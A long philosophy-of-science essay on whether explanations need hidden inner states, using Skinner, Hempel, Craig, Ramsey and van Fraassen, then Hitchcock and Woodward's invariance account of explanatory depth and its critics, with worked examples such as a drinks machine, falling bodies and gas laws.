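Behaviourism in its fullest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the claim that the sources of behaviour lie in the environment, so explanations need not ultimately refer to anything in the mind. B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist of the twentieth century, did not deny that inner states exist, but he thought they were "not relevant in a functional analysis", meaning an account of how behaviour depends on outside conditions. He called them mental way stations because they stand between those conditions and the behaviour. In Chapter 3 of *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he considers the advice that to get an animal to drink we should make it thirsty. The advice is useless unless we know how to make the animal thirsty, and once we know that, he thought, we can leave out the thirst.

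His argument, as Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, quotes it, concerns a causal chain with three links: an outside event that we can observe and control, an inner state, and the behaviour. Let h be the history of coins, s the state, c the next coin and r what the machine delivers. If the history fixes the state, and the state and the coin together fix the delivery, then

s = f(h) and r = g(s, c), so r = g(f(h), c)

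and the last equation does not mention s. Skinner concludes that psychologists can save themselves trouble by studying the third link directly as a function of the first.

The mathematics is correct, because whenever the chain has no gaps, some function gives behaviour directly from history. But the argument does not show how to find that function, and the easiest way may be to work out f and g first. The combined equation also holds only while f holds. Skinner makes an exception for a chain with a "weak spot", where one link does not determine the next. The engineer creates a weak spot when she moves the lever. After that, the history no longer determines the state, although the state still determines what a coin will buy.

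Skinner could reply that the hand is an outside force too, and that he asked only for explanations that end in such forces. This defends his claim that the causes of behaviour eventually lead back to the environment. But it doesn't show that the state is irrelevant, since the coins and the hand both affect the drink through the lever.

Other behaviourists kept mental terms but tried to define each mental state by the behaviour that would follow a stimulus. In Block's example, wanting an ice-cream cone might be defined as a disposition to reach for one when somebody offers it. But, as with Demetrius, the desire leads to action only in combination with other mental states. A person who mistakes the cone for a tube of axle grease won't reach for it, so the definition has to mention her beliefs. Defining S1 without mentioning S2 fails for the same reason.

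Many philosophers had accepted behaviourism because they thought the only alternative was a mind made of non-physical substance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* credits Fodor with helping to show that this was a false choice. An inner state can be hidden and have effects while being entirely physical, like a lever behind a panel. Fodor thought the strongest argument against behaviourism was that, as psychology matured, it needed more elaborate inner states and processes to explain its experiments. This is good evidence that psychologists can't easily do without inner states, but Skinner argued that they could do so in principle.

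### The theoretician's dilemma

Hempel saw that the same argument could be made against every science with hidden entities. He divided a science's vocabulary into observational terms, which people can apply by direct observation, and theoretical terms such as "electron" or "libido", which are meant to refer to things nobody can observe directly. The line between them is vague, but he thought the argument did not depend on exactly where it falls.

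Hempel starts from the generalisation that wood floats on water and iron sinks. It has exceptions, because some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. We can remove them by assigning every body a specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, and saying that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. For example, a hollow iron ball that weighs 800 grams and takes up 1,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.8 grams per cubic centimetre. The figure for water is 1, so the ball floats. Hempel treats specific gravity as a hidden quantity for the sake of the example, and then shows that we can do without it by writing that a solid floats if its weight divided by its volume is less than the liquid's.

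If every theoretical term were like this one, the following argument would succeed:

1. The terms of a theory either serve their purpose or do not.
2. If they serve it, they establish connections among observable facts. A law that connects those facts directly could then replace them, so they are unnecessary.
3. If they do not serve their purpose, they are certainly unnecessary.
4. Therefore the terms of any theory are unnecessary.

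The argument depends on the second premise. Specific gravity is an easy case because it has an explicit definition in terms of weight and volume. Hempel's harder case comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues, who defined what it is for a rat to expect food at a place L. Roughly, the definition is that if experimenters put the hungry rat on its training path, and block that path but leave others open, the rat will run down the one that points to L. In standard logic, however, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A rat asleep in a field would therefore count as expecting food at L, because nobody has put it on the path. Similarly, if being in S2 means that the machine delivers a drink if a nickel goes in, every machine is in S2 when nobody is putting in a nickel.

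The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed replacing such definitions with "reduction sentences". In the rat's case, the sentence is that if a rat is in the test situation, it expects food at L exactly when it runs down the path pointing there. For the sleeping rat, this gives no result instead of the wrong one. Observation now fixes only part of the meaning of "expects food", so we can't simply replace the term with an observational phrase. In 1958, Hempel also considered a stronger "if–then" that would express causal necessity, but thought that idea too unclear. The notion of an intervention is a later attempt to clarify it.

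### Craig's theorem

The second premise could still be true if we could replace a theory without defining its terms. The logician William Craig showed how to do this in 1953. His theorem applies to any theory in formal logic whose axioms a computer could recognise. For any division of the theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, there is a second theory that uses only the observational terms, has the same observational theorems, and also has axioms a computer could recognise.

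The proof starts with a computer listing all the theorems of the original theory by working through every possible proof. We then delete each theorem that contains a theoretical term. The remaining sentences could serve as axioms, except that we may have no way of telling that a given sentence is *not* among them, since it might still turn up however long the computer has run. Craig solved this by repeating each sentence as many times as its position on the original list. If the observational sentence A is the fifth theorem, the new axiom is "A and A and A and A and A", which is equivalent to A. To test whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the repetitions, run the original list to that number and check whether the observational sentence being repeated is there.

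The theorem shows that hidden states are never needed to deduce one observable fact from others. But the new theory usually has infinitely many axioms, which together list every observable consequence of the old one. For the drinks machine, they would include every row of every history table. The short summary about odd and even numbers of nickels would be just one more item on the list, if the observational vocabulary could express it. Nobody could write the list without the original theory, because the procedure starts by deriving that theory's theorems.

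Hempel also argued that scientists need theories for more than deduction. For example, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oil and ether, burns the skin, and catches fire in air warmer than 30°C. A chemist who finds that a sample has all the other properties will infer that it is probably phosphorus and predict that it will catch fire above that temperature. The prediction is reasonable but does not follow logically, since the theory states that all phosphorus has these properties, not that only phosphorus does. The theory is logically compatible with any observations, because it could be true in a world without phosphorus or anything else with that ignition point. Its only observational theorems are therefore truths of logic, and Craig's method, which keeps only the observational theorems, would leave the chemist with no basis for the prediction.

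Philosophers disagreed about this example for years. The chemist infers phosphorus from the evidence with some probability, and flames from phosphorus with certainty, but evidence that supports a hypothesis doesn't always support what follows from it. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* rejects the argument that a theory loses this kind of predictive power when Craig's version replaces it. But it concludes that the replacement may explain less than the original on each of the ten accounts of explanation it considers. If so, the theorem doesn't support instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and not descriptions of the world. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* reports that Hempel came to think the account of theories he had relied on in 1958 was misleading in several respects.

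### Ramsey sentences

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a more compact way of removing theoretical terms in the 1920s. First we write the whole theory as one sentence. For the drinks machine, this sentence joins the four rules with "and". Then we replace the names S1 and S2 with the variables X and Y, and put "there are states X and Y such that" in front. The result begins:

There are states X and Y such that a nickel in X buys nothing and leads to Y, and a dime in X buys a drink and leads back to X, and …

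This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. It has the same observational consequences as the original theory, and it is a single finite sentence if the theory had finitely many axioms. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* builds on Ramsey's proposal and argues that there is a general method for defining a theory's new terms. On this approach, to be in S1 is to be in the first of two states that are related to each other, to coins and to drinks as the sentence describes.

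The sentence that Ramsey's method produces doesn't name the hidden states, but it begins by affirming that they exist. Block calls this "reduction without elimination". The method therefore doesn't help a behaviourist who wants to avoid any commitment to inner states.

The sentence leaves open whether the states are positions of a lever, charges in a circuit or anything else that satisfies the description. If any property can count as a state, the sentence is too easy to satisfy. "Having taken an odd number of nickels since the last dime" is a property of the machine, and as long as people only put in coins, it meets every condition on Y. The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. He argued that if the variables can stand for any collection of things, it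 is almost trivial that some structure of the right kind exists.

### Constructive empiricism

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a scientist can accept a theory without believing in the hidden states it describes. On his view, constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody happens to observe. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons may use it to design experiments and explain their results, while believing only that it is right about what people can observe. Van Fraassen takes the statement that there are electrons literally, but remains agnostic about whether it is true.

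Van Fraassen calls something "observable" if human beings could perceive it without instruments from the right place. Jupiter's moons qualify, because an astronaut could see them from nearby, but electrons do not. The lever in the drinks machine is also observable, since only a panel hides it, so van Fraassen has no reason to doubt that it exists. His agnosticism would apply if the machine's state were the charge on a few electrons in a memory chip.

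In a well-known realist reply, Hilary Putnam said in the 1970s that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen thought that no miracle was involved, because scientists abandon theories that fail. The theories they still have are bound to be successful, just as the mice that survive are those that run from cats. Realists answer that selection explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not why a particular theory keeps succeeding when they apply it to new kinds of case. This is a good answer, although the caloric theory had a run of successes without being true.

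Ian Hacking's argument for realism relies less on the success of theories than on what experimenters can do with unobservable entities. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983) he describes physicists searching for quarks who sprayed electrons and positrons onto a tiny niobium ball to change its charge. He thought that people who can use electrons to affect something else have good reason to believe in electrons, whatever happens to the current theory of them. A constructive empiricist can describe the experiment as one in which turning a dial changes the reading on a meter. That description becomes less attractive when several quite different devices for producing electrons have the same effect, because it leaves their agreement unexplained.

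If nobody ever opens the drinks machine, the history table and the four rules are both empirically adequate. They differ only over what would have happened if someone had pushed the lever. Van Fraassen thinks the truth of such counterfactuals depends on what a speaker takes for granted in a given context, so he does not count them among the facts science has to get right. Anyone who thinks the four rules give a deeper account of the unopened machine must disagree with him about this.

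### When is a state a cause?

Even a realist should not believe in every hidden state, because a theorist can posit them for any system whose behaviour depends on its past. For the drinks machine, we can put two coin histories in the same class if every further sequence of coins would bring the same deliveries after either one. The histories then fall into exactly two classes, corresponding to S1 and S2. Someone could therefore work out the four rules without looking inside the machine, and use "S2" only as a label for a class of histories.

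Fodor discusses a similar worry about functional definitions. We might say that a machine's valves open because a valve opener opened them, where a valve opener is anything that opens valves. This explanation is true but trivial. Fodor would therefore allow functionally defined states only when some mechanism could perform the function and the theorist has an idea of what it would be like. A theorist can meet this requirement by writing the theory as a program for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and changes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. This prevents psychologists from explaining vision by positing an inner observer who sees. But a program shows only that some mechanism could produce the behaviour, not that the system we are studying uses it.

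In *What is Functionalism?*, Block (1996) describes a device with two states that outputs "odd" or "even" according to how many ones it has received. He then imagines shouting "one" twice at a bucket of water. If we call the water's physical configuration at the first shout S1 and at the second S2, and let the heat the bucket exchanges each time stand for "odd" and "even", the bucket matches the device perfectly. But this works only because we chose the labels afterwards. Block concludes that a real state must also lead to the right results for inputs the system did not in fact receive.

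That condition is necessary, but a machine can meet it even when the cause lies outside the machine. Suppose an attendant across the street watches the coin slot, keeps count and releases the drinks by radio. All the right counterfactuals are true of the machine, yet nothing inside it is S2. Block observes more generally, in a note, that an outside agent could make a machine obey its rules without any of its states causing another. If we count the attendant as part of the system, the system does have such a state, but it is in the attendant's memory or notebook.

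A third design, with no lever or attendant, punches a record of each coin on a paper strip. When a new coin drops, the machine reads back to the last dime and counts the nickels. Infinitely many strips correspond to S2. An engineer could put the machine into S2 by punching an extra nickel or by covering an existing one, and either change would have the same effect on the next customer. We can reasonably call S2 a cause here too, because the engineer can set it and the drinks depend on it, even though it has no fixed place on the strip.

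Gilbert Ryle would have resisted the search for a present state. He held that a brittle glass is one that breaks easily, and that its brittleness does not cause it to break. David Armstrong objected that when he thinks, something is going on in him, whether or not he ever speaks or acts on it. Armstrong seems to be right about systems that depend on their past. Coins put into a machine yesterday can affect today's customer only if they left a change in the machine that is still there. Such a system therefore always has some present cause to find, but the theorist's label may cover several causes.

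The psychologist Neal Miller showed in 1959 how experiments could test whether thirst, which Skinner thought he could leave out, is a single state. Withholding water from rats, giving them dry food and injecting them with salt solution all make them drink more. All three should also make the rats press a bar more often for water and accept more bitter quinine in it. A psychologist who avoids inner states needs nine connections, one from each treatment to each response. Including thirst reduces this to six, three from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the responses. If thirst is a single quantity and each response rises with it alone, two treatments that make rats drink equally must also make them press equally and accept equal amounts of quinine. If they don't, "thirst" is a label for several states that have some effects in common. The same doubt arises about the general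 factor of intelligence, which psychologists infer from correlations among test scores.

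## How does counterfactual robustness come in degrees?

The four rules for the drinks machine still hold after an engineer moves the lever, but the summary of coins and drinks does not. The rules fail, however, when the machine runs out of drinks or a bent coin jams the slot. Most generalisations fail under some change, so Hitchcock and Woodward grade them by the range of changes under which they hold.

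### Testing interventions

Hitchcock and Woodward give every explanation the same form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The capital letters are variables, meaning properties that can take different values, and the small letters are the values they actually have. The X's do the explaining, Y is what we want to explain, and the function g is the generalisation that connects them. One of their examples is an equation for the height of a plant:

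Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here X₁ is the amount of water the plant receives, X₂ is the amount of fertiliser, and U covers every other influence. Suppose each litre of water adds 2 centimetres, each gram of fertiliser adds 0.5, and U contributes 10. A plant that gets 15 litres and 20 grams then grows to 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 centimetres. According to the equation, it would have reached 60 centimetres with 20 litres. If that is true, the equation explains the plant's height, because it shows what the height depends on.

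A testing intervention sets the explaining variables to values for which the generalisation predicts a different outcome. Giving the plant five more litres of water is a testing intervention, but not if all the fertiliser is also withheld, because the predicted height is then still 50 centimetres. To explain anything, a generalisation must be at least approximately true of the system and correctly predict the outcome of some testing interventions.

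In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) uses a drug trial to explain what counts as an intervention. The researchers' decision must settle who takes the drug. It must not be correlated with other causes of recovery, as it would be if they gave the drug to the healthier patients. It must also affect recovery only through the drug, and not because patients know they are being treated. This definition uses the concept of causation, so it can't reduce causation to something simpler. Woodward accepts this but denies that the definition is viciously circular, because the researchers need to know about other causes of recovery but don't need to know in advance whether the drug causes it.

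The requirement excludes some generalisations that Hempel's account might admit. All men who regularly take contraceptive pills fail to get pregnant, so we can deduce that Mr Jones, who takes them, will not get pregnant. But he wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped, so the pills don't explain why he doesn't. Woodward also considers the generalisation that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes. Putting a penny into the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. The generalisation would still have been true if China had had different leaders or Mars had been elsewhere in its orbit, but any true generalisation holds under many irrelevant changes like these, so this kind of robustness doesn't make it explanatory.

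Hitchcock and Woodward therefore care about generality across other possible states of the *same* system. When a gardener asks why this plant is 50 centimetres tall, it matters how tall the plant would have been with more water, but whether the same equation holds for plants in another country is a different question. Woodward makes the same point about a spring whose pull is proportional to how far someone stretches it. Learning that many other springs obey the same equation doesn't help us understand this one any better, and the equation would explain its behaviour just as well if no other spring obeyed it.

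### Ways of being more invariant

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another. Some concern how accurately and over what range a generalisation describes the effect of a single variable. For example, replacing a rough value for the strength of gravity with a better one makes Galileo's law of free fall more accurate over the range it already covers. A generalisation may also hold over a wider range of values, or over values on both sides of the actual one rather than on only one side.

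Their example of a wider range is the van der Waals equation, which improves on the ideal gas law. For one mole of gas, the ideal law is PV = RT, where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and R is a constant. The van der Waals equation is

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

where a reflects the attraction between the molecules and b the room that they take up. In a large container the two equations agree closely. But if someone squeezes a mole of carbon dioxide into one litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal law predicts a pressure of about 24.6 atmospheres, while the van der Waals equation predicts about 22.1, which is much closer to the truth.

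The range must not consist of scattered points. To show this, Hitchcock and Woodward deliberately construct a bad version of Galileo's law. The real law is h = 4.9t², where h is the height of the fall in metres and t is the time in seconds. With heights of 5, 20 and 45 metres, their version would be

h + (h − 5)(h − 20)(h − 45) = 4.9t²

At each of those three heights one of the brackets is zero, so the formula gives the correct time. But for a fall of 10 metres it gives about 19 seconds instead of about 1.4, and for 21 metres it makes t² negative. Changing the height from 20 metres to 45 is a testing intervention, and the formula gives the correct time under it. Hitchcock and Woodward still deny that the formula explains anything, and compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. They suggest requiring a generalisation to hold under all testing interventions within some neighbourhood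 of the actual values.

The plant equation has a different weakness. The result depends on how the gardener changes the water. Pouring a month's supply on the plant the day before measuring it will not make it much taller, and a high-pressure hose may damage it. We can improve the equation by replacing total water with a separate variable for each week of the growing season. The new equation holds under more interventions because it accounts for when the water arrives.

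A generalisation may also be less sensitive to background conditions, meaning circumstances it doesn't mention. Such insensitivity isn't enough for explanation, since the claim about Clinton's coins was insensitive to most background conditions and explained nothing. But Hitchcock and Woodward argue that when a background condition does make a difference, the generalisation has left out a variable on which the outcome depends, and the remedy is to add it. They think including such variables is perhaps the most fundamental way in which one explanation can be deeper than another. Their main example compares Galileo with Newton.

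### Galileo and Newton on falling bodies

If we ignore air resistance, Galileo's law gives the time for a 20-metre fall as √(20/4.9), or about 2.0 seconds. On Mars the same fall takes about 3.3 seconds. The law doesn't explain the difference, because the number 4.9 depends on properties of the Earth that don't appear in the equation.

In Newton's theory it does. A planet of mass M and radius R pulls an object of mass m at its surface with a force of GMm/R². Since acceleration is force divided by mass, the object accelerates at GM/R², whatever its own mass. An object that starts from rest and accelerates steadily at a rate a falls ½at² in time t, so

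t = √(2hR²/GM)

Mars has about 0.107 times the Earth's mass and 0.532 times its radius. Its surface gravity is therefore 0.107/0.532², or about 0.38, times the Earth's, and a fall from the same height takes about 1.6 times as long. Changing the Earth's mass is an intervention on a variable in Newton's theory, whereas for Galileo's law it is a change in background conditions.

An astronaut with a stopwatch could replace 4.9 with 1.9 and predict falls on Mars accurately. But she would then have two formulas, each with an unexplained number, and no way to work out the number for a third planet. Restricting Galileo's law to falls on bodies with the Earth's mass and radius would remove the exception, but Hitchcock and Woodward point out that the restricted law still gives no information about what would happen if the mass or radius were different.

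Galileo's law also fails for very long falls on Earth, because gravity is weaker higher up. If we again ignore air resistance, the law gives a fall time of about 19 minutes from a height equal to the Earth's radius. Newton's theory gives about 35 minutes, because gravity at that height is only a quarter as strong as at the surface.

Newton's theory therefore explains Galileo's law as well as particular falls. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a 1948 footnote that they could not say what makes deriving one law from another explanatory. We can derive Galileo's law from Newton's theory, but also from the conjunction of Galileo's law and a law about gases. Hitchcock and Woodward can tell these cases apart. Changing the Earth's mass or radius would make Galileo's law false, and Newton's theory implies which law would replace it. No change to the variables in the conjunction would make Galileo's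 law false and replace it with another.

Newton's contemporaries disagreed about whether his theory explained anything. In *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, Jansson (2014) describes how Leibniz rejected it because it seemed to let bodies act on each other across empty space, which he did not accept as a causal explanation. Newton replied that his laws did explain the motions, although he had not found the cause of gravity. Jansson thinks Newton's position was sensible, and that causal theories of explanation make it look confused. Woodward answers that the theory does describe a causal relationship, since the idea of a cause doesn't rule out action at a distance. But as Jansson points out, someone could doubt action at a distance because of what experience has taught them about causes, without misunderstanding the word "cause".

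Hitchcock and Woodward could give a more accommodating reply, because they allow that some explanations show what an outcome depends on without citing a cause. One example is a derivation showing that planets' orbits are stable because space has three dimensions. Similarly, Newton could have known how the motions depend on mass and distance while leaving open whether the dependence was causal.

### When depth and accuracy conflict

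Newton's theory is both deeper and more accurate than Galileo's law, but depth and accuracy don't always go together. A theory of how plant cells take up water would hold under many changes that disrupt the plant equation, such as a drought or a flood. But it might predict an ordinary plant's height less accurately than the equation does, because the equation's coefficients come from measuring such plants under ordinary conditions. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that a deeper theory can be less accurate, and conclude that depth has more than one dimension.

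Hitchcock and Woodward cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that the same happens in physics. Physicists base the law for the decay of an unstable isotope mainly on direct measurements. To derive such a law from quantum mechanics, they have to ignore some influences and drop small terms from the equations, and the result is often less accurate than the law based on measurements. Hitchcock and Woodward do not commit themselves to her account of physics, but they agree that accuracy and depth can conflict.

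This concession makes it awkward that they list greater accuracy within the same range as one way of being more invariant. They acknowledge that it might be more natural to treat accuracy as a separate merit, and that seems clearer. Otherwise an accurate summary of ordinary cases and a rough theory with a wide range would both count as deep, the first for its accuracy and the second for its range.

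### Kitcher's unification account

Philip Kitcher offered a different account of explanation in the 1980s. As Hitchcock and Woodward quote him, science advances understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena "using the same patterns of derivation again and again". This reduces the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. The account extends naturally to depth if we call an explanation deeper the more it unifies. Newton's theory would then be deep because the same pattern of argument covers tides, planets and falling stones.

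Kitcher also rejects the explanation that cites Mr Jones's pills. We can explain every man's failure to get pregnant by his sex, so citing the pills for some men would add a second pattern. He similarly rejects explaining the flagpole's height by its shadow, since we explain the sizes of most objects without mentioning shadows.

Hitchcock and Woodward object that unification depends on a generalisation's scope, meaning the number and variety of systems to which it applies. Their example is the generalisation that the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. It has enormous scope and could be used in countless derivations. But they conclude that it isn't explanatory at all, because it is unclear what intervening on its variables would involve, and because it would have been false if conditions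 in the early universe had been slightly different.

Another of their examples compares two circuits of nerve cells. One occurs in animals as different as snails and humans, and the other in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the widespread circuit have much greater scope, but those about both circuits might hold under exactly the same interventions on the circuits' structure. If so, it seems odd to say that we understand the widespread circuit better.

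They also object that Kitcher can't allow for shallow explanations. He rejects the pill explanation because another explanation unifies more. By the same reasoning, Galileo's law would explain nothing, because Newton's theory unifies more, and Newton's theory would explain nothing, because Einstein's unifies more still. If Kitcher instead counts explanations that unify less as shallow, he must also accept the pills as a shallow explanation of why Mr Jones isn't pregnant.

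A defender of Kitcher could reply that Galileo's law fits the Newtonian pattern as an approximation for short falls, while the claim about pills fits no good pattern. This weakens the objection, but it makes the worth of Galileo's law depend on a later theory, even though the law seems to have explained falling times before Newton's theory existed.

Scope can still be good evidence of invariance. Nobody can change Jupiter's mass, but astronomers can compare planets of many different masses to help work out what would happen if one planet's mass changed. Wide scope and deep explanation therefore often go together, which may be why Kitcher's account seems right in so many cases.

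### Generalisations with exceptions

*Ceteris paribus* generalisations raise a different difficulty. The rule that people try to get what they want, other things being equal, has more exceptions than anyone can list. Critics suspect it means only that people try to get what they want except when they don't. If so, the rule could never be false and would be empty.

Fodor replies to this charge by comparing psychology with geology, which has a rule about meandering rivers. Geologists can't list the exceptions to their rule in geological terms either, because some depend on the weather and others on what people build. But other sciences can explain the exceptions, and nobody concludes that the rule has no content. The comparison shows that psychology shares this problem with an accepted science, but not what gives either science its content.

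Fodor tried to do this in a 1991 paper, and Woodward calls the resulting view the "completer" account. In its simplest form, "All Fs are Gs, other things being equal" is a genuine law if there is some further condition C such that everything that is both F and C is G, but neither F nor C is enough alone. C completes the law, whether or not anyone knows what C is.

Woodward argues that this condition is much too easy to meet. He considers the claim that all human beings with normal brains speak English with a southern American accent. The claim is false, but it has a completer, because a normal brain together with the right upbringing does produce the accent. It would therefore qualify as a *ceteris paribus* law, though nobody would accept it as one. Woodward also doubts that a condition nobody knows about could give anyone understanding.

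The reply from invariance starts with the effects of changing the variables in the generalisation itself. If engineers straightened a bend in the river, we would expect the outer bank there to erode less. If Demetrius came to believe that Hermia would never marry him, we would expect him to lose this motive for killing Lysander. Both expectations could turn out to be false, so neither rule is empty. The claim about accents does poorly by the same standard, because it would not hold for almost any other upbringing.

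To use a generalisation, a scientist has to know that it covers the case at hand, but doesn't have to know exactly where its range ends. Woodward points out that physicists explained electrical phenomena with Maxwell's equations long before they knew that the equations fail at very small scales. He also argues that listing an exception doesn't by itself improve an explanation. For example, physicists expect Einstein's theory of gravity to fail below a certain tiny length. Adding "above that length" to the theory may remove the exceptions, but it doesn't help physicists work out what happens below it.

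A generalisation can explain something even if it holds only in one place and time. Woodward discusses Eric Veblen's study of a New Hampshire newspaper, the *Manchester Union Leader*, between 1960 and 1972. A change from below-average to above-average coverage was associated with a 22 per cent increase in the vote for the candidate the paper favoured. Readers elsewhere might react differently, and so might the same readers if the conservative paper began to support liberals. The coverage still helps to explain the votes if the paper could change them by changing its coverage.

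We can have evidence that a case falls within a rule's range before we see whether the rule comes out right in that case, so "it holds within its range" can mean more than "it holds except when it doesn't". For example, biologists can test whether a particular gene in mice follows Mendel's law of segregation, and then rely on the law for crosses they haven't yet made. They found that one gene for taillessness does not follow it, but they did not have to abandon the law for other genes. Psychologists can likewise test a rule about belief and desire by changing what people believe, though it is harder to be sure that they have changed nothing else.

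### Comparing ranges of interventions

If a generalisation is deeper when it holds under a wider range of interventions, there must be some way to compare ranges. Marcellesi (2012), in *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, argues that none of the obvious ways works. Counting interventions fails because every explanatory generalisation holds under infinitely many of them. In his example, the position of a car's gear stick determines which gear the car is in. If this generalisation holds when he moves the stick with a particular hand movement, it also holds for infinitely many very similar movements.

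A defender can compare ranges without counting what is in them. Woodward had already proposed that one range is larger than another if it contains all of the other and something more. The whole numbers, for example, include all the even numbers and more, even though there are infinitely many of each. This is enough to rank Newton above Galileo, at least approximately, and the van der Waals equation above the ideal gas law. It gives no ranking when neither range contains the other, as with a law about genes and a law about prices.

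Woodward handles some of these cases by considering how important the interventions are to the science in question. His example is the Phillips curve, the historical pattern in many Western countries of low unemployment when inflation was high. The economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not use the pattern to reduce unemployment for long. Higher inflation would create jobs only while workers or employers mistook a general rise in prices for a change in their own favour, and they would soon notice the mistake. Economists regard this as a serious failure because they want their basic generalisations to hold when people learn new information. They are much less concerned that a nuclear war would also disrupt the curve.

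Marcellesi responds by comparing two generalisations that purport to explain why a sample of water in a freezer is frozen. The first holds under interventions that are no more important than the second's, and it answers a narrower variety of questions. But it seems to give the deeper explanation, because the cause it cites is proportional to the effect, meaning neither more nor less specific than the effect requires. If so, neither the importance of the interventions nor the variety of questions answered is the right measure of depth.

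The best reply is to concede that proportionality is a separate merit. Woodward, in *research interests*, a page about his own work, lists it among the features of causal reasoning that he went on to study. But according to Marcellesi, Hitchcock and Woodward use "depth" and "goodness" as synonyms for the quality of an explanation. They would have to stop doing so and treat range as only one of the things that make an explanation good. Their account would then clearly rank two explanations when the range of one contains the range of the other and they are otherwise equal. In other cases, the ranking would depend on what researchers in a field, or a particular investigator, wanted to know.

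### Irrelevant factors

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, objects that a wide range can make an explanation worse by bringing in irrelevant facts. His example is Kepler's law of areas, according to which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One explanation uses a general theorem about angular momentum, a quantity L that depends on a body's mass, its velocity and its position relative to a chosen point. For a planet of mass m that sweeps out area A around the sun,

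L/m = 2 dA/dt

where dA/dt is the rate at which the area grows. According to the theorem, L changes only if a force has a turning effect around the sun. Gravity pulls the planet straight towards the sun and has no such effect, so L stays constant and the area grows at a constant rate. The theorem also covers sideways forces and systems of many bodies, and it shows exactly how the rate would change in each case.

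Newton gave a simpler argument. Suppose the sun is at S and a planet moves from A to B in one short interval. With no force acting on it, the planet would travel the same distance along the same line in the next interval and reach a point c. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal areas, because their bases AB and Bc are equal and they share the corner S. Now suppose that at B the planet gets a push towards the sun. It ends up at C instead of c, and the line from c to C is parallel to SB. The triangles SBc and SBC share the side SB and have the same height above it, so their areas are also equal, however strong the push is.

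Newton's argument shows that the law of areas would hold even if gravity were twice as strong or changed from year to year. The explanation from angular momentum uses the full quantitative law relating force to acceleration, but the law of areas doesn't depend on all of it. Imbert concludes that Newton's argument is the better explanation. The invariance account doesn't give this result, because each explanation answers questions that the other can't, so neither range of questions contains the other.

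He proposes a different measure, the range of circumstances in which the explanation shows that the explanandum would *still* hold. Removing irrelevant premises widens this range. He accepts that the kind of generalisation Hitchcock and Woodward prefer is useful for control, since an engineer wants one equation for many cases, but he thinks this usefulness is different from explanatory depth.

A defender can reply that the two explanations address different questions. If we ask how fast the area grows, the explanation from angular momentum lets us answer more questions about what would have happened. If we ask only whether the areas are equal, the variable to be explained has just two values, yes and no. Changing the strength of gravity leaves the value at "yes", so it isn't a testing intervention by Hitchcock and Woodward's own definition. Adding a sideways push changes the value to "no",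 and Newton's triangles show why. The strength of gravity therefore counts as irrelevant on the invariance account, but only after someone has specified exactly what needs explaining. Imbert would answer that the rate at which the area grows is a legitimate physical quantity, and that the equality of the areas is one fact about it. That is true, but we can still ask about the equality alone.

Imbert's own measure also has the strange result that Galileo's law explains a two-second fall more deeply than Newton's theory does. Galileo's law and a height of 20 metres are enough to derive a fall of 2.0 seconds. Both would still be true on any planet with the same surface gravity, whatever its mass and radius, and even if Newton's theory were false. An explanation from Newton's theory and the Earth's actual mass and radius holds in fewer circumstances, so it is less deep by this measure. Imbert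 warns that his measure can't stand alone, because it would then make every fact its own best explanation. To put Newton ahead, he would need a further condition, most obviously that an explanation should show what the strength of gravity depends on.

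## Must a deep theory describe the system's parts?

A doctor can know that a substance kills without knowing how, much as Newton knew what gravity does but not what carries it. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, such knowledge is enough for an explanation. Other philosophers think a deep theory must also describe what the system is made of and how it works inside.

### Poison and cyanide

Pober and Schwitzgebel compare two explanations of a man's death, that he swallowed poison and that he swallowed cyanide. Poison is roughly anything that harms people who swallow it, so the first explanation rules out hypothermia but little else. It is still a causal explanation, because the man would have lived if he hadn't swallowed the poison. But "cyanide" names a chemical with a particular structure, a carbon atom bonded to a nitrogen atom, and chemists can use that structure to work out how it affects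 the body. Cyanide disables an enzyme that cells need in order to use oxygen. A doctor who knows this can predict that the blood in the man's veins will still be rich in oxygen, and that a substance that binds tightly to cyanide, such as the form of vitamin B12 that hospitals use as an antidote, could save him. Nobody could predict either fact from knowing only that he had swallowed poison.

Schwitzgebel (2012, published 2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, had already proposed a way to separate deep theories from superficial ones, partly to explain why his own theory of belief is superficial. His definition starts from a set of observable features that need explaining. A theory of a property is superficial if it identifies having the property with a pattern in those features. It is deep if it identifies having the property with something else that explains, causes or underwrites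 the pattern. On a superficial theory, for example, being a cat might consist in having fur, four legs and a habit of chasing small animals. On a deep theory, it might consist in having a certain evolutionary history. A perfect copy of a cat that came together by chance out of stray matter would be a cat on the superficial theory but not on the deep one, because it would have all the visible features but no ancestors. Schwitzgebel adds that deep theories aren't always better or more scientific.

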